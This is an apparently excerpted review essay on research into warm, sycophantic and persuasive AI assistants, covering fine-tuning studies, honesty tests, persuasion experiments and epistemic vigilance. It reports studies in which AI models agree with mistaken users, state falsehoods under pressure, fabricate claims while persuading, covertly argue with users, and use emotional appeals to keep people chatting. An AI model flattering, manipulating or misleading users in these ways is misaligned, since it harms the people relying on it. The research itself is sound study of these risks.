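The models lost an average of 6.3 points after training on replies in the original tone and 5.9 after training on warm ones. The loss from warm training is nearly as large as in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, but training with no change of tone lowered scores just as much. The trivia scores are less clear, because Llama and Qwen each lost four points more with the warm replies, while DeepSeek lost nine points fewer. The trivia test also counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected wording, so it may have marked chatty but correct answers wrong.

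### Putting the two controls together

Let T be the rise in errors from fine-tuning on these conversations whatever their tone, W the extra rise from a warm tone, and C the extra rise from a cold one. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are roughly

T + W ≈ 7 and T + C ≈ 0,

so W − C ≈ 7. Shi and colleagues' results are roughly

T ≈ 6 and T + W ≈ 6,

so W ≈ 0. For both sets of figures to hold for the same models, C would have to be about −6. A cold tone would have to improve accuracy by almost exactly as much as fine-tuning reduced it. That might happen in one model, since short and direct answers could well be more accurate. But Ibrahim and colleagues' cold versions of both Qwen and GPT-4o ended up close to the originals, and it would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to cancel in both.

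A simpler explanation is that T was larger in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Their models had only about 8 billion parameters. They were also trained on about five times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues' models, at twice the learning rate used for most of those models. The only model in the *Nature* study that lost general knowledge was the one with 8 billion parameters, and it had no cold version. Fine-tuning may do more harm to small models.

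Ibrahim and colleagues trained the cold version of GPT-4o more gently than the warm one because it was less stable, so comparing the two may exaggerate the effect of tone. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would show directly how much of the 7 points comes from warmth, but neither team did this.

A developer can also make a model warm through its prompt. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so fine-tuning for warmth can't have caused any errors that follow. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with fine-tuning, but two models still did up to 12 and 14 points worse when users stated wrong beliefs. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five increasingly warm prompts, from a plain one to one that asked it to write like the user's closest friend. Its score on school mathematics fell with each warmer prompt, from 91.5% to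 84.6%.

The friendliest prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long instructions led it to set out its reasoning. But the same prompt cut its score on medical exam questions from 55% to 43%. Warm instructions can cause errors, but their effect varies a lot between models and tasks.

### Honesty after warm training

Shi and colleagues' own results also make it hard to rule out that warmth itself does some harm. They built a smaller set of 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests more closely, so that fine-tuning would do less damage. Warm training on these examples barely changed Llama's scores on trivia, misconceptions or medicine, but all three models did worse on MASK, a test of honesty.

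MASK pressures a model to state something false, for instance by asking for an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. It then compares the result with the model's answer to a plain question. The table gives the percentage of honest responses. In the adaptive version, the tone of the training examples depended on the subject.

| Model | Before training | Warm tone | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
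| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Warm training lowered honesty in every model, and each warm model scored below its adaptive version. The test has only 125 prompts, so each score could easily be off by several points. The experiment also had no version with an unchanged tone. In the larger experiment with ChatGPT conversations, the warm models were more honest than the ones trained on the original replies. Still, one model's honesty fell from 50% to 27% while it kept its factual knowledge. That looks a lot like what Ibrahim and colleagues describe, where a model can still produce the right answer but gives it less often.

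Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model. A second model scored each reply on understanding of the user's feelings, warmth of expression and attention to the user's unspoken need. The reward combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a low score on any one sharply lowered the result. The reward also included smaller terms for length and general quality, but nothing checked answers against a reference.

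The model's empathy in replies to counseling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score on MASK fell from 26% to 20%, while its scores on mathematics and misconceptions stayed the same. These results come from one model and one training run. No comparison run rewarded something other than empathy, so the losses could again come from the training itself rather than from the added empathy.

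They found little sign that warm training made models more sycophantic, but their test could hardly have detected an increase. They asked models for a view on philosophy, politics or language research after the user had given one, and Llama already chose the user's view 96% of the time before warm training. Ibrahim and colleagues tested wrong beliefs about facts, where the original models disagreed with the user much more often, so agreement had more room to increase.

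The teams also found different effects of emotion. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions, their warm models lost only about one point more than the originals on trivia, misconceptions and medical exams, and the pattern varied. Emotion could also lower the original models' accuracy. Llama's fell from 43% to 29% on a set of medical reasoning problems, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

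### Matching the tone to the question

If warmth does harm mainly when users need a correction or a precise answer, developers could use it more selectively. In Shi and colleagues' adaptive training, the examples used a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a firm tone for mistaken users, a professional tone for medical and safety questions, and a warm tone only for people who wanted emotional support.

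Adaptive warmth reduced some problems that uniform warmth did not. The share of questions on which Llama resisted the user's opinion rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, still very low, and its rate of safe responses rose from 81% to 89%. But its score on a programming test fell from 43% to 32%, and by most measures the adaptive models showed less empathy than the uniformly warm ones.

Assigning a tone by subject is also too crude for many messages. The father's question about antibiotics is medical, contains a mistake and comes from someone in distress, so it would qualify for three tones. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing the tone for each message. When a prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to do something like this, its trivia score stayed at 75%, compared with 62% under the prompt that asked for warmth everywhere. But the model showed less empathy in counseling replies than it did with a plain prompt, apparently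 because it treated warmth as unnecessary even there.

### Does a warm tone persuade?

The evidence above concerns how often a warm assistant is wrong. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether it is also more persuasive. Their 407 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, they decided on the budget again. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but it was warm with some people and neutral with others. For some, it also explained the arguments in terms of their work or hobbies.

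The neutral assistant without this tailoring was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced people's loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points. The assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral one without tailoring. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on decisions. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

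Warmth here meant emojis and a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question". This was friendly and slightly flattering, but not empathetic, and it may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood risk. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which emoticons made people seem less competent in formal settings, and in which cold but competent sources were more persuasive when people wanted to be accurate. Participants rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 out of 7, so it wasn't cold.

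The warm answers were also easier to read, and warmth no longer had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for length and readability. The experts and the assistant disagreed about an invented project, so there was no right answer. The experiment can therefore show how far people's views moved, but not whether warmth made them worse at spotting errors.

### A quiz with a friendly chatbot

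An earlier experiment by the same researchers used questions with right answers, and its result points the other way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three, and participants could look things up online. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one in a friendlier style, opening with "Amazing question!", using emojis throughout and ending with an offer to explore the topic further.

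People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's (p = 0.030). They also seemed to agree more often with its right answers, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). In the researchers' logistic models, warmth multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1 for wrong answers and 1.9 for right ones. Someone with an even chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's answer would have a 67% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the warm one and a 66% chance of accepting a right one.

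If those estimates are accurate, warmth made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers but barely changed how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, much as Claude's arguments seemed to do in the quiz with paid persuaders. But the estimates are uncertain, and the effect of warmth was not significant when the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together (p = 0.077). Their models also adjusted for people's trust in chatbots and their ratings of how hard each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after seeing its answers, so warmth may have affected the ratings too.

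Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. Each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked. That depended far more on the person, as 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one.

Both experiments used praise and emojis, so a difference in the kind of warmth can't explain why the results disagree. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters more when people are uncertain, and that participants had little reason to care about an imaginary flood barrier. That may be right, but they haven't tested it.

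Studies of other agreeable personas don't settle whether agreeableness makes errors more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. They also cite a study in which people saw a warmer chatbot as less risky but no more acceptable. Trust and perceived risk may well influence uptake, but they aren't the same as believing a false claim.

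### When the assistant takes your side

Agreement has a much clearer effect on people than tone does. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans on how sycophantic replies affect people in a quarrel. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or the forum's readers. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

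| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People's messages to the other person also differed. 75% of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

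People also liked the replies that misled them. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments that measured trust, they trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". These preferences give developers a reason to keep the behavior, although OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

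One experiment varied tone separately from agreement, making half of the sycophantic replies and half of the non-sycophantic ones friendly and human-like, and the rest neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either. In another experiment, telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but didn't change how much it influenced them.

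Every reply in these experiments either approved or disapproved of what the person had done, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. The experiments didn't measure how either group would have felt without any advice. The forum's verdict is a rough substitute for a right answer, and people who are easily convinced that they were right in a quarrel may not be as easy to convince about antibiotics. But Cheng and colleagues found similar effects in all three experiments, including the one in which people discussed their own lives.

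Sycophantic replies are common enough for this to matter. The same paper tested 11 models on 2,000 forum posts in which readers thought the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Which effect has better support?

The evidence that making an assistant warm causes errors is stronger than the evidence that a warm tone makes people believe them. Five models made more errors after being fine-tuned for warmth, and several did after only a change of prompt, though how much of the fine-tuning effect is due to warmth is still disputed. The evidence on belief comes mainly from two experiments with emojis, which had conflicting results, and one with friendly wording, which found no significant effect.

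Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and people accept half of them, so they form 10 false beliefs. If warmth adds 7.4 wrong answers and changes nothing else, the number of false beliefs rises to about 14. If warmth also raises the chance that people accept a wrong answer to 67%, as the estimate from the multiple-choice quiz suggests, the number rises to about 18.

But warmth could mislead people even if a warm tone persuades nobody. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models more often agreed with users who were wrong, and Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer of themselves when a model agreed with them. Neither team tested both steps together. If both findings hold for medical questions, a warm assistant would be more likely to agree with the father that antibiotics will cure his son's flu, and its agreement would make him more certain, whatever its tone.

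## Attention and the amount of information

A warm reply may keep people in a conversation for longer, which gives the assistant more chances to change their minds. Developers who depend on subscriptions or advertising also have reasons to want long conversations. Whether longer conversations lead people to accept more false claims depends partly on what "attention" means.

An assistant can catch a reader's attention, for example by putting "Safe together" in bold above the reply about naproxen, and hold it, perhaps by offering a timetable. Both affect whether the woman reads on. An assistant can also give the reader details to think about, such as how many hours each drug lasts, and these give the woman a reason to believe the wrong answer.

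Researchers measure how much information an assistant gives people by counting the checkable factual claims in a conversation, which they call its information density. Attention is harder to measure, and the large experiments on AI persuasion are mostly about information.

### Distracted students

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, gives good reason to expect attention to protect people from bad arguments. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do that judge the message by its arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo called the central route to persuasion. Other people rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise, the peripheral route. If the model is right, attention should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

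The best-known evidence comes from a 1976 experiment by Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock. Students listened to a message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The faster it flashed, the less they could think about the message. A Macmillan textbook figure based on the data, *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, shows the results for a proposed cut in tuition. Students with little distraction agreed with the cut more if they heard strong arguments and disagreed with it if they heard weak ones. For highly distracted students, the strength of the arguments made no difference.

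Petty and Cacioppo counted an argument as strong if it mostly led people to have favorable thoughts when they considered it carefully, and a false argument can pass that test. The monastery register that Claude invented for its quiz partner might well have passed, and so might the naproxen reply, which the woman could read three times without finding a flaw. The way these students treated strong and weak arguments therefore doesn't show that an assistant that made people concentrate would help them tell true claims from false ones.

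Petty and Cacioppo reported another experiment in 1984 that is more relevant to information density. Students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a new compulsory exam. Those who thought the exam would come too late to affect them agreed more with the proposal after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Those who expected to sit it found nine strong arguments more convincing than three, but nine weak ones less convincing. So a large number of claims can itself persuade people who aren't examining them.

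### Interesting but beside the point

A text can also draw readers' attention away from its main points. Education researchers call material "seductive details" when it is interesting but irrelevant to what a reader is supposed to learn. In the 1990s Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer gave students a short illustrated explanation of how lightning forms. Some students got a version with extra details, such as what lightning had done to a football player's uniform. Those students remembered fewer of the main steps and were worse at applying the explanation to new problems. In later meta-analyses, the average loss of learning was roughly a third of a standard deviation.

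These experiments measured learning, so they don't show that interesting asides make people accept false claims, but they do suggest an indirect risk. An assistant might begin an answer about painkillers with the story of the chemist who tried ibuprofen on his own hangover. A reader who remembers the story but forgets the warning about stomach bleeding will be less able to spot the error when someone later tells her that ibuprofen and naproxen are safe to take together.

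### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of an assistant make it persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

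Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The advantage was 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5, which the paper gives as 41% and 52%. (The paper's figure of 6.1 points for GPT-4o's message would make the first percentage 48%.) A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The advantage may come from the dialogue itself or from the extra material. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, so people probably read far more than 200 words. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this more directly with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, while others got a single message that answered the reasons they had given for believing it. The single message reduced belief about as well as the dialogue. Perhaps dialogue helps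 mostly because it lets an assistant learn a person's reasons and answer them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models' instructions. In the basic prompt, they instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they gave it a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective strategy was providing facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point.

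GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers counted the factual claims in the conversations. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

This doesn't prove that each extra claim adds 0.30 points, because the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned. A prompt that asks for facts also changes how a model argues, and perhaps how knowledgeable it seems. The correlation behind the estimate was high on average (0.77), but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

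### More claims, and more false ones

The models' claims were mostly accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 466,769 of them for accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

But accuracy fell when the most persuasive models were prompted to give facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted this way, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

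Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how an assistant would perform with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and tailoring.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.8 |
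| Accurate claims per conversation | about 4.7 | about 15.8 |

The bottom two rows multiply averages, so they are approximate. The share of inaccurate claims understates the problem, because it roughly doubles while the number of inaccurate claims a person reads rises more than sevenfold. She also reads over three times as many accurate claims, so she could end up both better informed and more misinformed.

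These experiments measured opinions on policy questions, which have no agreed right answer. If a false statistic persuades someone to support a new rail line, that person isn't necessarily wrong to support it. The results show how many false claims accompanied the persuasion, but not how many each person believed.

### Why the errors look like a by-product

Persuasion and inaccuracy could go together in two ways. False claims could be unusually persuasive, because the facts don't limit how striking invented evidence can be. Or people could respond to the number of claims, and a model that has to produce many could get more of them wrong. On most policy questions, a model told to keep supplying evidence will eventually run out of well-established facts and may then use weaker or invented ones.

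Hackenburg and colleagues changed the models in ways that help separate these explanations. In the table, reward modeling means a second model selected, from at least twelve possible replies, the one predicted to change the person's mind most. For fine-tuning, the researchers used 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
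|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling, Llama models | +2.32 points | −2.22 pp |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 pp |
| Instruction to fabricate, largest Llama | −0.73 points (not significant) | −2.51 pp |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 pp |

Instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. This is weak evidence that false claims aren't especially persuasive, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a drop to expect much change in persuasiveness.

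Fine-tuning is more informative because it raised accuracy by nearly 5 points without making the models less persuasive. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion when the total number of claims was held constant.

So the errors were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. If each claim really added 0.30 points, an assistant that left out its 6.8 inaccurate claims would lose about 2 of its 15.9 points, and it would lose nothing if it could replace them with accurate ones. This is encouraging for developers but less so for readers, because it also means that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

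### Debaters and a slower AI

Researchers also tested the role of information in the contests between AI systems and human experts by removing some of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than did 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers slowed one group of AI systems to about the debaters' speed and shortened their replies to about the debaters' length. They also coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

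The coached debaters lost to the ordinary AI by 4.1 points but tied with the slowed one (a difference of 0.0, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the ordinary one. People also rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

Liu and colleagues had linked Claude's persuasiveness in the quiz to emphatic words such as "absolutely". That explanation doesn't hold here, because the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did. The number of claims was a much better explanation, accounting for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness across 13 groups of humans and AI systems.

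The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made about 4.6 afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully, or perhaps people lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for each of the AI's replies.

Extra claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points, whereas a rate of 0.30 points per claim would have meant a drop of 7.5. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted claims differently. Based on the later study's figures, doubling the number of claims would add about 2.6 points, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40.

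The participants were very poor at noticing false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", their answers were almost uncorrelated with the share of inaccurate claims (r = 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but participants apparently couldn't tell which kind they were talking to.

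In a separate experiment, the AI also changed people's behavior. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so it again relied on information.

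### When fewer facts are enough

In experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that an assistant doesn't always need many facts to persuade people. In one condition, they told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This roughly halved the length of the replies and cut the number of claims by about a third, but had no detectable effect on how much people's belief in the theory fell. Telling the AI to persuade without any evidence or reasoning made it much less effective.

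This may still be consistent with the idea that more claims persuade more. If doubling the claims adds about 2.6 points, removing a third of them would lower persuasion by only about 1.5. Costello and colleagues had 137 people in the short-reply condition and had planned their sample to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a much smaller loss.

The facts in these conversations were also chosen to answer the specific reasons each person gave. Someone who thinks the moon landing was staged because the flag seems to wave may need one fact about flags in a vacuum more than nine facts about rockets. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related explanation for their results, that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on the one a listener finds convincing. An assistant that chooses claims to address the listener's reasons could then be just as persuasive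 with far fewer of them, and would have fewer chances to get something wrong.

The conspiracy experiments also show that the same ability can correct errors. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. Neither change weakened the effect. People became less confident in a false belief because they had seen relevant evidence against it, as one would hope careful readers would.

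### Do people read critically?

A person who pays attention can still read passively. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Apparently, many people see little point in arguing with an AI because they think its position is fixed.

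In Liu and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, participants who believed that their human partner was an AI complied no more than the rest. But the quiz had right answers and prizes for accuracy, so participants, unlike people chatting about exercise, had a reason to question what they read, whoever had written it.

A long, instant reply may also discourage people from arguing back, because new claims arrive before they have dealt with the last ones. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but note a problem. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people form without much thought should fade faster. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the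 humans had.

That is weak evidence against the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people, because both effects had nearly disappeared and the remaining estimates were uncertain. Researchers could test the idea more directly with Petty and Cacioppo's method, by giving people either a few claims or many, making the claims either well or poorly supported, and distracting half of the readers. If extra claims made the message more persuasive even when they were poorly supported and people were reading closely, attention would offer little protection.

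People seem to become more critical when they know what an assistant is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw a chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions before talking to it. The disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 of the British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. Costello and colleagues found no such reduction when they disclosed the AI's aim, perhaps because the evidence against a typical conspiracy theory is strong enough to convince even a suspicious reader. But most everyday errors come from an assistant with no persuasive aim to disclose, so a warning of this kind wouldn't have helped the woman with the naproxen.

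### Keeping people in the conversation

Some assistants do try to prolong conversations. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Several popular ones often answered a goodbye with an emotional appeal, such as a hint that the user was leaving too soon or a promise of something interesting to come. In experiments, such replies increased how much people wrote after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

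Those experiments were about use, and a person who stays to tell a chatbot off isn't necessarily more willing to believe it. The slowed AI kept people talking for 6.4 turns on average, about as long as the ordinary AI (6.5), but persuaded them much less. Staying in the conversation evidently wasn't enough without the extra information. In the quiz with paid persuaders, people became less willing to follow Claude the longer they dealt with it.

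Prolonged use could still matter if an assistant kept returning to the same claim over weeks or months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third did the same, but finished with a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

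Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

Openness itself probably doesn't explain the difference, since telling people about a chatbot's aim tends to make it less persuasive. More likely, a chatbot that has to wait for a subject such as tariffs to come up gets few chances to argue, and a passing remark in an answer about something else contains few claims, whereas the open conversation gave people a whole discussion of the policy. If so, the result fits the other evidence that what people read about an issue matters more than how long they have used the assistant. Effects could still be larger on subjects that people raise with an assistant every day, such as their health or their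 marriage.

### Getting people to listen

Political scientists have long separated receiving a message from accepting it, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this distinction to chatbots. Roughly,

average effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who do.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models from four leading developers were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but researchers can make sure that people in an experiment receive the message. If a chatbot moved people by 10 points but only 1 in 100 voters would discuss politics with it, it would move the average voter by 0.1 points, while an advertisement that moved people by half a point and reached half of all voters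 would move the average by 0.25 points.

This may be why large effects in experiments have not obviously changed politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of such effects in the real world, even though every political campaign can now use the technology. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that turning AI's ability to persuade into influence may be harder than it looks. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own results, since few people may choose to spend nine minutes on a dense political argument unless they are paid.

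There is much less evidence on attention than on information. The large experiments varied models, prompts, speed and length, but none varied how closely people read while keeping the text the same. A bold heading or a closing offer to continue might affect belief by leading more readers to the facts or by changing how carefully they read them, or it might have no effect on belief. To find out, a researcher would need to add the heading to both true and false answers and see which ones people accepted.

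Limited attention also protects voters better than it protects people who ask for advice. A campaign has to find someone willing to talk about tariffs, whereas the woman with the bad back started the conversation herself, on a subject she cared about. She would probably have read the whole reply even without bold type or an offer of a timetable.

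## Whether true claims have an advantage over false ones

The woman could still have doubted the reply after reading all of it. People often reject advice, and if they reject bad advice much more often than good advice, they have some protection from an assistant's errors, however fluent or kind the assistant is.

Listeners may be able to sense when someone is misinforming them. True claims may also have better evidence behind them, so anyone arguing for a false claim would soon run out of good points. But invented evidence might be just as persuasive to a listener who can't check it.

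### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance*, on evolutionary grounds, that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Listeners gain from hearing the truth, while speakers gain from saying whatever has the effect they want, true or not. If listeners believed everything, speakers would mislead them so often that listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people still listen to each other, they must adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

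On this view, vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but also watch where they are going, usually without noticing that we do.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people automatically accept what they are told and reject it only afterwards, if at all. In one of his experiments, people read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. When something distracted them from the verdict, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. A later experiment by Hasson and colleagues included statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and people did not automatically accept these.

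The woman with the bad back has good reason to care whether her answer is right, so she should be vigilant, but she needs evidence to judge whether its source is reliable. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant has to be both competent and benevolent, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. But judging someone's competence on each new topic takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. They are also poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behavior, even with training.

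Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, has since argued more broadly that people are not gullible and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) describes one of the main defences, people's tendency to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) similarly explains people's reluctance to take advice as sensible caution, since an adviser's interests rarely match their own exactly.

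This kind of caution protects people only when their beliefs are right. A pharmacist would reject the naproxen reply because it contradicts what she knows. A customer who already believed the two drugs were safe together might reject the pharmacist's correction for the same reason. General caution makes people accept fewer claims, but it doesn't by itself make them better at telling true claims from false ones.

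### Fewer reasons to doubt

Assistants may also give people less to be suspicious of. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, starts from the idea that people look for reasons to doubt a claim, such as hesitation or a hidden motive, and accept it if they find none. A chatbot doesn't hesitate and has no obvious stake in being believed. Its helpfulness and polished prose are real but take almost no effort to produce. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals". This is a hypothesis, and Maynard allows that people may learn to discount these qualities, as they learned to discount advertising.

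In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers five ways people check an online source. They ask whether it has authority, is written as an expert would write, has plausible content, is right about things they already know, and agrees with other sources. Magnus argues that chatbots frustrate most of these methods.

Testing a source on a subject you know is perhaps the most tempting way to check it, but the test can mislead you about an AI assistant. An assistant can be much better on common questions than on rare ones, and users mostly know the answers to common ones. The test works better on a guidebook, because if it is right about the town where you live, it would be a coincidence if the author's knowledge ended exactly where yours did, so you have some reason to trust it about the next town. In 2023, Magnus found that ChatGPT could give a good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy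 of science and then get an obscure related thesis badly wrong. Newer assistants make fewer such mistakes and can look things up, but they can still do much worse on rare questions.

### The same model on both sides

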